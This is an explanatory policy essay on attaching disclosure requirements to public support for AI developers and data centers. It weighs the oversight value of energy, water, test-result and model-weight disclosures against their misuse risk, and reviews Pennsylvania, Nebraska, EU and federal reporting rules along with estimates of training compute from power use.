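# Disclosure conditions on public support for AI developers: which help safety and which aid proliferation

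## What are disclosure conditions on public support for AI?

Under a disclosure condition, a company agrees to reveal specified information in return for government support. Governments support AI by waiving taxes on computers, leasing out land, lending money, speeding up permits and giving away time on public supercomputers. This support goes to AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build AI models, and to the owners of data centers, which house the computers those models run on. A company that breaks the condition loses the support or pays a penalty, and the government may also take back what it has already given (a clawback).

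Governments already attach conditions to public support. Miller (2026) reports in *State Responses to Data Center Growth* that 32 states require a data center to meet a minimum investment, from $5 million to $500 million, to get a tax incentive, and 17 require it to create a certain number of jobs. A disclosure condition works the same way, but requires the company to supply information.

### Conditions, laws and promises

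Suppose a company buys $600 million of servers for a new data center in a state with a 6 percent sales tax, so it would owe $36 million. The state offers to waive the tax under a disclosure condition, which requires the company to report every year how much electricity the site uses and how the models trained there scored on safety tests. If the company stops reporting in the third year, the state ends the exemption and, if the agreement includes a clawback, bills the company for the $36 million. A company that wants to keep its test scores private can pay the tax and report nothing. The size of the tax therefore limits what the state can ask, since a company will turn down the offer if it expects disclosure to cost more than $36 million.

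Now suppose the state passes a law requiring every data center above a certain size to report the same facts. A company can no longer avoid reporting by paying the sales tax, and it is fined for a breach whether or not it ever took public money. If the state instead does nothing, the company may still announce on its website that it will publish the figures. It may do so for years, but if it stops, the state has no exemption to withdraw and usually no penalty to impose.

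In June 2026, Pennsylvania's House of Representatives passed a bill that would make the state's sales-tax exemption for data center computers depend on a certificate from the Department of Revenue. To get one, a company would have to file details of its ownership, energy supply, water plans and hiring (Hall, 2026, *Pa. House passes data center ‘pause’ along with Shapiro’s plan*). Craig Williams, a Republican representative, objected that the richest companies would pay the 6 percent tax and ignore the terms. The next day the House voted 197 to 5 to repeal the exemption altogether, which would have left the state with no exemption to withhold from companies that didn't disclose.

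Neither bill had become law by July, but the state budget created a reporting duty, described in E&E News' *Pennsylvania budget demands details on data centers*. Data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts must report their energy and water use whether or not they claim the exemption, which lawmakers left in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pennsylvania Lawmakers Skip Over Data Center Moratorium Proposals and Tax Breaks* (2026).

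Williams's objection has some force. Microsoft turned down tax breaks in St. Joseph County, Indiana, in early 2026 as part of a wider pledge not to seek local ones, according to Power 107's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks*. That pledge is voluntary, and a company that keeps one like it also avoids any condition attached to the money. Conditions are still attractive because an agency that already gives out leases or grants can often write terms into them without waiting for a legislature to regulate a whole industry.

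### What governments give, and to whom

The most common state support is the sales-tax exemption. Data center owners pay no sales tax on servers, cooling equipment or generators, and in 11 states, by Miller's count, they pay none on electricity either. The saving recurs because owners have to keep replacing equipment. Hong (2026) reports in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* that some of it lasts as little as three years, and cites an estimate by the Tax Foundation, a research group, that a $5 billion data center could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on machinery. At a 6 percent sales tax rate, the exemption on $1 billion would be worth $60 million a year.

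Counts of the states that subsidize data centers range from 36 to 40, depending on the source and what it includes. The National Conference of State Legislatures, a research body for the legislatures, counted 37 in February 2026, all with at least a sales-tax exemption. By May its figure was 38, according to McWard (2026), *Data Centers*. Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies and wants these ended, counted 36, but its study covered only sales and use tax exemptions, according to Business Report's *State subsidies for data centers are often concealed*. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) counts 40 because it includes subsidies of any sort, such as low utility rates. Thirty-eight is the best figure for tax incentives, but fewer states are open to new applicants, because Maine repealed all its data center subsidies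 in 2026 and the governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio have paused theirs.

The exemptions have cost far more than states expected. Virginia gave up $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, about 16 times its early projections, and Texas gave up more than $1 billion, against a first estimate of $130 million, according to Bloomberg Tax. *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson 2026) reports estimates of $2.5 billion in lost state and local revenue for Georgia in 2026. No reliable national total exists because 14 states do not publish their losses, according to States Newsroom's report on the Good Jobs First study. Only 11 states name the companies that benefit.

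Whether sales tax exemptions for data centers count as public support is disputed. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, and for good reason, so data centers are getting ordinary treatment. If so, a disclosure condition would place a burden on data centers that other businesses with the same exemption do not carry. But most states have written special investment and job thresholds for data centers, which an ordinary exemption would hardly need. For attaching conditions, the label also matters less than the state's ability to withhold the benefit.

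The largest federal benefit is bonus depreciation. A company that buys equipment normally deducts the cost from its taxable income over several years. Under the usual five-year schedule for computers, it deducts $200 of a $1,000 server in the first year, $320 in the second, and the rest over the next four years. Bonus depreciation lets the company deduct the whole $1,000 at once. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the company saves $210 in the first year instead of $42. The extra $168 works like an interest-free loan from the Treasury, because the company has no deductions left for that server in later years. A company that buys more servers every year keeps postponing the tax. On $10 billion of servers, the first-year difference is $1.68 billion.

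In 2025, Congress made the full deduction permanent for property acquired after January 19 of that year (IRS 2026). The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), which estimates the cost of tax laws for Congress, estimated that this would reduce revenue by $362.7 billion over 2025–2034 across all industries. Technology companies took $152.3 billion of the $1,160.6 billion that businesses deducted this way in 2022, though the tax they saved was much smaller than the amount they deducted. The figures for individual companies come from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group critical of such tax breaks. An ITEP analyst told The American Prospect (2026) that Microsoft had gained close to $12 billion from depreciation in the previous year and Amazon $6.5 billion. ITEP puts Meta's saving in 2025 at $5 billion.

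Any business that buys qualifying equipment can claim the deduction on its tax return. No official approves the project first, so officials have no chance to negotiate disclosure, and requiring it would take a change in the tax law. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation, the tax form does not show what kind of equipment the deduction was for. The Treasury therefore cannot tell from the form how much of the benefit went to AI servers.

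Other federal support does pass through an official's hands. President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, tells the Secretary of Commerce to set up financial support for large data center projects and for the power plants, chips and other equipment they depend on. A project qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load; officials can also designate projects on other grounds. The order lists several forms that the money could take:

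- Loans, in which the government is the lender, and loan guarantees, in which it promises to repay a private lender if the company cannot. A guarantee costs nothing unless the company defaults, but it lets the company borrow more cheaply.
- Grants and tax incentives.
- Offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits in advance to purchase what a project will produce, such as electricity. A guaranteed customer makes it easier to find investors.

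The same order directs the Departments of the Interior and Energy to authorize sites on federal land, and allows the Secretary of Defense to lease land on military bases through competition. It also shortens the wait for permits, partly by letting more kinds of project skip a full environmental review. Such a review normally produces a public document, so outsiders learn less about a site when it is skipped. The order does not state the monetary value of these benefits or require companies to disclose anything about their models.

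Electricity deals come mostly from states and utilities. Some states give data centers special electricity rates, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities complains that data centers and utility regulators make such deals out of public view. Published state figures for lost tax revenue do not include these deals.

Public support can also take the form of computing time. A government builds or rents a large cluster of AI chips and lets chosen users run their work on it for free or below the market price. The users tend to be universities, start-ups and smaller developers, which cannot afford their own clusters.

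The type of support also determines who has to disclose. Tax exemptions, land and power go to the owner of the data center, and many developers rent their computers. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models largely on machines from Amazon and Google. The owner can report how much electricity the site uses but may know little about the models inside. Support in the form of computing time goes to the developer, who knows about the models. Google both owns data centers and develops models, so a condition on its tax exemption could in principle require disclosure about its models.

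### What a company could disclose

Energy use is the simplest item to disclose. A company can report a site's peak power draw in megawatts and its annual electricity use, often alongside its water use.

The other items concern the model. The kind of AI model behind a chatbot takes the user's text as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a prediction of the next piece of text. The model weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. During training, a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the predictions. The finished weights are stored as files. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without the developer knowing, and can train it further, for instance to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

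The architecture specifies the components of a model's calculation, their sizes and how they connect. It does not include the numbers the model learns in training. The training recipe is the data mixture, the settings and the sequence of steps that turn the architecture into a capable model. A competitor with the recipe would still need the chips and the data, but could skip many failed experiments.

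An evaluation tests a model by giving it a set of tasks and scoring how it does. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could help cause serious harm, for example by guiding someone through making a pathogen or by breaking into a computer network. "Test results" can mean a single score or the full list of questions with the model's answers. If the answers include working instructions for an attack, publishing the full list is riskier than publishing the score, because readers could use the instructions.

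Who gets the information matters just as much. The recipient may be the public, a regulator, a government testing body or an approved outside reviewer. A disclosure is restricted when only named recipients get the information and they must protect it. For instance, a developer could let government testers query an unreleased model without handing over its weights or publishing anything.

### Two kinds of "transparency"

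Most existing proposals fall into two largely unrelated groups. The first comes out of local fights over data centers. By February 2026, lawmakers in 14 states had proposed at least 27 bills to end tax incentives or tighten their terms on energy, water and construction, according to Bloomberg Tax's *States Target Data Center Tax Breaks With Rollbacks, Guardrails* (2026). Minnesota lawmakers proposed banning non-disclosure agreements for any subsidized project, and Iowa lawmakers proposed making the state report the revenue it loses. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, wants to end the state's last tax exemption for new data centers and still make operators publish their energy and water use, Robinson reports. Disclosure would then be a general legal requirement rather than a condition of support. *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the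 industry, calls for job standards and for public studies of an incentive at least 90 days before officials approve it. These proposals concern power, water, money and work, and the disclosures would not show what a model trained in the building can do.

In the second group, governments offer land or computing time and want information about the models. Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed in January 2025 and President Trump later revoked, linked federal sites for data centers to government evaluation of the models. European and South Korean programs offer public computing time to developers who agree to release their models' weights.

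People in both groups call what they want transparency. Executive Order 14318 also uses the word, defining a "transparency project" as one whose permit schedule officials may post on a public website. A governor who promises transparency from data centers may mean disclosure of their water use, the company behind a shell firm, or the date of a permit decision. A safety researcher probably means test results, and some advocates of open models mean the weights. Water figures don't help someone plan an attack, but published weights give that person the whole model.

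## How can the oversight value of a disclosure be weighed against its misuse risk?

A government requires a disclosure in the hope that whoever receives it will spot a danger and prevent it. The same information may help someone else do harm. To compare the two effects, an official can ask what the recipient can do with the information, what it adds to public knowledge, who else will learn it, and whether anyone can take it back. A simple formula combines the answers:

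net value = p·H − n·q·M

Here p is the chance that the disclosure prevents a harm of size H, so p·H is its oversight value. The number of people or groups who could do a particular harm only with the disclosure is n, the chance that each of them does it is q, and the size of that harm is M.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help people break into an electricity grid, and the full results include working instructions for an attack. All the numbers that follow are invented, with harm in millions of dollars. If the government makes the developer publish everything, there is a 2 percent chance that some reader spots a danger in time to prevent $1 billion of damage. Publication also gives 1,000 extra people the means to do $1 billion of damage, and each has a 0.01 percent chance of doing it:

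0.02 × 1,000 − 1,000 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 20 − 100 = −80

If the developer instead sends the results only to a government testing body, fewer people study them, so p falls to 1.5 percent. Two extra people gain the means to attack, perhaps dishonest employees of the testing body, and the net value is 15 − 0.2 = +14.8. Publication would break even if it enabled 200 extra people, because their expected damage would be 20, the same as publication's expected benefit.

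Nobody knows the real numbers. Still, most disputes about openness in AI turn out to be disputes about one of these terms, usually n.

### Does openness favor attackers or defenders?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argued that each kind of openness should be judged separately, since a developer can be open about one thing and closed about another. He thought that sharing safety techniques was clearly good, provided it did not give away too much else. Sharing source code and scientific methods worried him because it would let rivals catch up. A developer with a two-year lead can spend six more months making a finished system safe, but if rivals were close behind, it would lose the lead to whichever of them skipped the safety work. Those rivals count toward n even though they mean no harm, and for them q is the chance that they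 cause an accident.

Bostrom also argued that letting outsiders review a system would improve its safety more than its performance. Developers get constant feedback on what their system can do but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, argues that disclosure can also change what companies compete over. If companies have to publish their safety measures and let others verify them, a company with weak measures attracts scrutiny, and its rivals gain by doing better. This is compatible with Bostrom's worry about the spread of code and methods, because a company can describe its safety measures without releasing either.

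Bostrom's main concern was the race between developers, while Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined deliberate misuse in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They argued that publication helps an attacker only if the attacker can apply the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. The people who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. A well-staffed intelligence agency may already know what a paper contains, and an amateur may not understand it. Who falls in the zone also depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight mostly helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and model weights help those who could not afford to train the model.

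Defenders gain from publication if a fix exists and is easy to distribute. Software companies can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys. Some knowledge, such as the design of a uranium centrifuge, has hardly any defensive use.

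Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often resemble the lock problem. They cited criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no software update can remove. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so their argument is not a general case for secrecy.

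Many computer security specialists presume the opposite, because they distrust "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works instead of fixing its flaws. Attackers tend to find the flaws anyway, while people who would have reported them never get to look. Bommasani and colleagues argue that obscurity will not work for AI either, but they would publish only general information about risks and would give the details of a specific flaw first to those who can fix it. Their argument therefore supports publishing that a model did well on the grid test, but not the attack instructions.

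AI has since put the security rule itself under strain, because models can now search published code for flaws very quickly. Cal.com, a scheduling platform, closed its source code for this reason in April 2026, according to the OECD's *Cal.com Closes Source Code Due to AI-Driven Security Threats* (2026). The software developer Willison (2026) reports that Britain's National Health Service also closed code it had made public. The Government Digital Service, which advises British agencies on technology, responded with *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* (2026). It advises keeping code open by default because attackers may already have copies, hiding code makes fixing it seem less urgent, and defenders can use the same AI tools. The point about copies is strong for code that has been public for years, since closing it barely lowers n, but it doesn't apply to model weights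 or test results that have never left the developer.

Evidence on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders is mixed. By October 2025, defenders sometimes had only days to fix a software flaw after its disclosure, according to the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts increasingly expected attackers to have the edge, at least in the short term. An attacker needs only one of the many ways in that a defender has to guard. However, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI agents attacked one another's systems while defending their own. When a defense counted only if the system also stayed in service, attackers and defenders did about equally well. But both sides in those contests worked under the same constraints, whereas a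 hospital may take months to install a patch.

Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a similar one another way. A well-funded attacker may steal a model or use a foreign one, while a small organization defending its network may be unable to do either. In Commey's illustration, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43 years, assuming each group's chance of finding one stays constant over time. After one year, 39 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still have no substitute, so releasing the model at the start would help a larger share of the defenders. But amateur attackers have almost no other way to get a similar model, so they would gain nearly the full benefit of a release.

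A government could try to get around this by giving defenders the model first and publishing it later. Commey calculates that if defenders need two years on average to put their protections in place and attackers need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start works only 11 percent of the time.

Commey's results depend on assumed numbers. Keeping the model under the developer's control was the best policy in 7.7 percent of cases when the assumptions varied over a narrow range, and in 32.3 percent when they varied over a wide one. The calculation is most useful for showing that n has to be estimated separately for spies, criminal groups and amateurs.

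### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A disclosure's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what already exists, and one way to measure it is to count only the extra people whom the disclosure enables to cause harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to assess marginal risk for open-weight models. The analyst first names the threat and the likely attackers, then works out how much of that harm already happens and what defenses are in place. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily new defenses could reduce it, and states what remains uncertain.

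Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also made two trial assessments of their own. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools. They found it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models could be adapted to depict a particular person and ran on ordinary computers. The judgment about software flaws dates from early 2024, and Cal.com's decision two years later shows how quickly such an assessment can become outdated.

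Measuring marginal risk requires a baseline, and a developer can choose one that makes its model look safe. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If each of ten successive models raises risk by 5 percent over the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small increase even though total risk has risen by 63 percent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this gradual increase to the frog in slowly heating water. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety policies even allow them to weaken their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

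Shevlane and Dafoe proposed that researchers who would justify publishing by saying someone else soon will anyway should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This question suits a government writing a disclosure condition, because the condition will apply to every company that takes the support. If ten companies each publish a little more about how to train a dangerous model, the government should add up what all ten reveal. It should also report the risk compared with a world without AI, to show the total, and compared with existing models, to show what this disclosure changes.

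Most evaluations of open-weight models still do not compare them systematically with existing tools and models, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to quantify the risk, which is to estimate how often an attack succeeds without AI, using historical rates, past incidents and expert review, and then estimate how AI changes each step. For attacks that have rarely or never happened, these estimates rest mostly on expert judgment.

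### Access without a copy

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a way to let people use a model without giving them a copy. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests to the model and get answers back. The developer can monitor the requests, block a user who breaks the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

Shevlane prefers this because practical know-how does not divide neatly into safe and unsafe parts. Someone who knows enough to use a technology for good usually knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users could find a substitute online and then use it without restriction. Recipients can also pass information on, and the developer cannot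 take it back.

The same approach works for oversight. A reviewer can send the developer a program that examines the model, and the developer runs it and returns the results. Shevlane compares a related idea to a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. But the reviewer has to trust that the developer ran the program honestly.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that deeper access makes a review more rigorous. It also gives reviewers more that they could leak. In the formula, p and n both rise, though n probably rises much less. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still largely decide how much access reviewers get. A disclosure condition would require any company that takes the support to provide that access.

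Critics object that structured access concentrates power in the company that runs the servers. Shevlane replies that governments could set the rules for who gets access. He adds that if everyone has a copy, each person can use the model freely but nobody has a say in how others use it. His reply depends on governments setting such rules, and it moves some of the power to them. Hosted models can also be misused, because users can get around a developer's safeguards, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. An analyst should therefore examine how well these safeguards work before counting on a low n.

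### Transparency for show

Some scholars warn of "transparency washing", in which companies publish information and nothing else changes. Breaking p into steps shows the danger. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the grid results reveal a real danger, a 30 percent chance that the testing body then recognizes it, and a 10 percent chance that it acts in time. Multiplying these gives the 1.5 percent in the example. If the testing body has no power to delay a release or demand a fix, and nobody else acts on its warning, p is zero and the net value of the restricted disclosure drops from +14.8 to −0.2.

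Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability. But they argue that journalists, academics and civil society groups can also act on public information, and that governments should plan in advance how they will analyze disclosures and use them in decisions. Only the advice about planning helps with restricted disclosure, because a testing body can ignore a private report without anyone noticing. A condition is much harder to treat as a formality if it names the test result that triggers a response and the official who must respond.

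### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats n as a known number, but a best guess can be badly misleading. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that publication enables 100 extra people and a 10 percent chance that it enables 10,000. The likelier figure gives publication a net value of +10, but the average, 1,090 people, gives −89. A government can publish a restricted report later but cannot recall a published one, so this kind of uncertainty is a reason to begin with restricted disclosure.

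Restricted reports can leak. If a leak would enable the same 1,000 people as publication, the restricted disclosure in the example has no net benefit once the chance of a leak reaches about 15 percent. Disclosure to a testing body with poor computer security could easily be worse than no disclosure.

Outsiders' defensive work, however, favors publication. Thousands of readers may find dangers that a small testing body misses, and publication would be better than restricted disclosure if they raised p from 2 percent to more than about 11.5 percent. Readers may also repair the weaknesses that attackers would use. If their repairs cut q to a tenth, publication would be worth +10, not far below the restricted option.

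*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to cases where uncertainty is high or harms are hard to measure, and points to methods from climate planning that test a policy against many possible futures. An official can do a rough version of this by changing the numbers and checking whether the ranking changes. In the example, restricted disclosure stays ahead of publication under most changes, but falls behind if n is very small or outsiders contribute a great deal.

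The formula also leaves out public trust. People who distrust the company or the government cannot check a review that both keep secret, and may reasonably suspect it found something embarrassing. The testing body can publish its overall finding and say whether the developer fixed the problem, without releasing the attack instructions.

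## What does reporting energy and water use reveal?

Energy use is simple to disclose because electric utilities already meter their large customers. Climate XChange's *State Policy Toolkits for Data Center Regulation* says electricity regulators need to know how much power a site will use, when its use will peak and how far it can cut back. If they overestimate, someone pays for power lines and plants that nobody needs. Residents want to know whether the site will strain their water supply. An official who oversees AI would ask whether someone could have trained a powerful model at the site, and energy figures give a partial answer.

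### Senator Warner's bill

In July 2026, U.S. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*. The bill would end bonus depreciation for most AI data centers, though owners of buildings with a high environmental rating could keep it. It would also require operators to report the energy and water use of any data center that draws 25 megawatts (MW) or more.

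The reporting duty does not depend on the tax break. An operator would have to file the same report whether it lost the deduction, kept it because of a green building, or never ran any AI. The bill would therefore create an ordinary legal duty rather than a disclosure condition. Congress could create a condition by keeping the deduction only for operators that report.

The yearly report would give the site's monthly electricity use, its peak demand for the year and its average power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site with a PUE of 1.2 uses 120 megawatt-hours for every 100 that its computers use, and most of the other 20 go to cooling. Operators would also report their monthly water use and its source, long-term power contracts, and backup generators and fuel.

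Each report would cover the previous calendar year and be due by December 31, so officials might not see the figures for January 2027 until December 2028, nearly two years later. New sites would have to file forecasts 180 days before opening. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports site by site, and the bill makes no exception for trade secrets.

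Local officials often cannot share such figures because they have signed nondisclosure agreements with developers. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had such an agreement, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*. AI Now wants Congress to prohibit these agreements in large development projects. Warner's narrower bill would cancel any term that stops a town or utility from giving federal or state officials the required information, but a company could still use an agreement to hide other facts, such as a tenant's name. Officials could also ask the utility for its own figures and compare them with the operator's.

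An operator that negligently failed to report would face a fine of up to $50,000 a day, and one that knowingly withheld or falsified a report would face up to $100,000 a day. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, estimates in its *Methodology* that a site typically costs $30 billion per gigawatt, or $3 billion for 100 MW. A full year of fines at the higher rate would total $36.5 million, about 1.2 percent of the cost of a 100 MW site. That may still be enough to get operators to report, since they can compile most of the report from their own meters and bills.

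The bill has a gap for data centers that serve both the federal government and other customers, and this could matter more than the size of the fines. The director of the Office of Management and Budget would decide how much of the reporting duty applies to these sites, and could allow exemptions for national security. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud computing to federal agencies, so some of the largest AI sites might report very little.

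### Monthly conditions and yearly state reports

AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes a disclosure condition for any data center project that receives federal support, including bonus depreciation. The project would report its energy and water use to a federal agency every month. Before opening, it would enter month-by-month forecasts in a public database. It would also name every company involved, including shell companies, financiers, and the site's operators or end users. The agency would rely on independent data, such as audited utility invoices, instead of the company's word. A project that failed to report could lose its permit and face a clawback.

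The names of the end users may be the most useful item on this list for AI oversight, because officials would know which developer to ask about the models trained at a site. Warner's bill does not require these names.

Nebraska has already enacted a simpler duty. Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1010* (2026), which the governor signed in April, requires every data center with a peak demand of 10 MW or more to file a report by September 30 each year. The report lists the site's owners, address, floor area, electricity and water use, and tax exemptions. The requirement applies whether or not the company receives public support.

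Nebraska asks for one annual electricity figure. A site that ran at full power for three months and shut down for nine could report the same total as one that ran at a quarter of that power all year. Monthly figures would let an official looking for a large training run tell the two apart.

*Data Centers in Nebraska* (2026), by Bold Alliance, a campaign group that worked on the legislation, calls the reports public disclosures. But under the law they go to a state department and a legislative committee, and the law's reporting section does not require either to publish them. The same section does require utilities to post on their websites the yearly energy use of cryptocurrency mines.

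Another part of the Nebraska law relies on restricted disclosure. A customer that asks for more than 20 MW at one site must tell the utility whether it has made a similar request elsewhere that could lead it to withdraw this one. The utility needs to know this before it builds anything, but it is not allowed to share the answer.

### Europe's confidential database

The European Union collects more detail than Nebraska but publishes less of it than Warner would. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of installed computing equipment to report by May 15 each year on their total energy use, the energy used by their computers, their water use, their server capacity, and their incoming and outgoing data traffic.

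Article 5 of the regulation makes each site's figures confidential. The Commission can see them all, and national governments can see those for sites on their own territory. The public gets only national and EU-wide totals and averages.

Schmidt and Joyner found in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (2026) that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had proposed this clause in identical words. The Commission's first draft already limited publication to aggregated data. The new clause also blocked freedom-of-information requests for data on individual sites. Ten legal scholars told the reporters that the clause could break EU transparency rules, and in May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to drop it, according to Joyner and Schmidt in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental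 footprint* (2026).

Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that officials feared operators would stop reporting if the figures became public. Yet even with the figures kept secret, only 36 percent of eligible data centers, about 770, had reported by April 2026, and the Commission considered 80 percent of the data reliable. Perhaps even fewer would have reported without the clause, but stronger enforcement seems a more direct way to increase reporting.

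The Commission now wants to publish information about each site. In September 2026 it proposed a rating scheme, described in its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The European Parliament and the member governments had two months to examine the proposal. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) summarizes a July draft that would give each site public grades from A to G for its PUE and its water efficiency, starting in August 2027. These grades measure efficiency, not size, so a 1 MW site and a 1,000 MW site could both get an A.

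Water use is a poor guide to how much computing a site does, as the water grades show. A site gets an A if it uses no more than 0.1 liters of water for each kilowatt-hour its computers use, and a G if it uses more than 1 liter. Suppose two sites each run 83 MW of computers all day. One uses 0.1 liters per kilowatt-hour, or about 200,000 liters that day, and the other uses 1 liter per kilowatt-hour, or about 2 million. They do the same amount of computing but cool their machines differently.

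A town's water supplier also needs to know how much water a site will use on the hottest days, when demand is highest. Several of the bills in Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) therefore call for reporting the most water a site will use in one day. Warner's monthly totals could hide high use during a very dry week.

### From megawatts to training compute

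Some AI laws apply only to models whose training took more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. An official can estimate a model's total, called its training compute, from a power reading.

Take a site that draws a steady 100 MW and has a PUE of 1.2. Dividing 100 by 1.2 leaves about 83 MW for the computers. Assume that each AI chip needs 1.67 kW, including its share of the servers and the network. The site can then run about 50,000 chips:

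100,000 kW ÷ 1.2 ÷ 1.67 kW ≈ 50,000 chips

Now assume that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that training uses 40 percent of this speed on average, since chips spend some of their time waiting for data. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and places extra duties on its developer. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The run in the example would pass the European threshold in about 6 days and the Californian one in about 58.

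The same assumptions show how much computing a site could do at the size where each reporting duty begins:

| Size of site | Chips | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 500 kW of computing equipment (EU threshold) | 300 | 9 × 10²³ |
| 10 MW in total (Nebraska threshold) | 5,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 25 MW in total (Warner threshold) | 12,500 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 MW in total (the example) | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

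A 25 MW site would need almost eight months to reach 10²⁶ operations. Warner's threshold would therefore cover most sites where a developer could train a model covered by California's law, if the whole run takes place at one site. It would miss some smaller sites that could pass the European threshold within 90 days. The EU's reporting duty begins far below either level, so most of the sites it covers are probably irrelevant to AI oversight.

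### Why the estimate is weak

The estimate depends most on the type of chip. Epoch rates Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, because most of the largest training runs now use less precise numbers that the chip can process faster. Using that rate would by itself double the estimate to 3.1 × 10²⁶.

Newer chips also do more work with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s and 237 MW of power for its computers. That is about 840 H100s per megawatt, compared with 600 in the example. Epoch projects almost 2,300 per megawatt at the same site by the third quarter of 2028. An official still using 840 then would underestimate the computing done there by nearly two-thirds.

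An error in the PUE matters much less. Epoch assumes 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most other owners, and using 1.4 instead of 1.2 lowers the estimate by only 14 percent. The disclosures in Warner's bill include the PUE but not the number or type of chips.

Many published estimates assume that chips draw the maximum power their manufacturer lists, according to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025). If they draw less, a site could be running more chips than one would estimate from its meter reading.

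Even an exact chip count would not show what the chips were doing. A site that answers chatbot users' questions can use as much electricity in a month as one that trains a model. The difference shows up only over much shorter periods. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) that a meter taking at least two readings a second could detect this cycle. In tests on simulated data, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with a 1 percent rate of false alarms, when the operator did not try to hide the training. A real site may be harder to read. Warner's report would combine the more than 5 million readings such a meter takes each month into a single total, which would not show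 the cycle.

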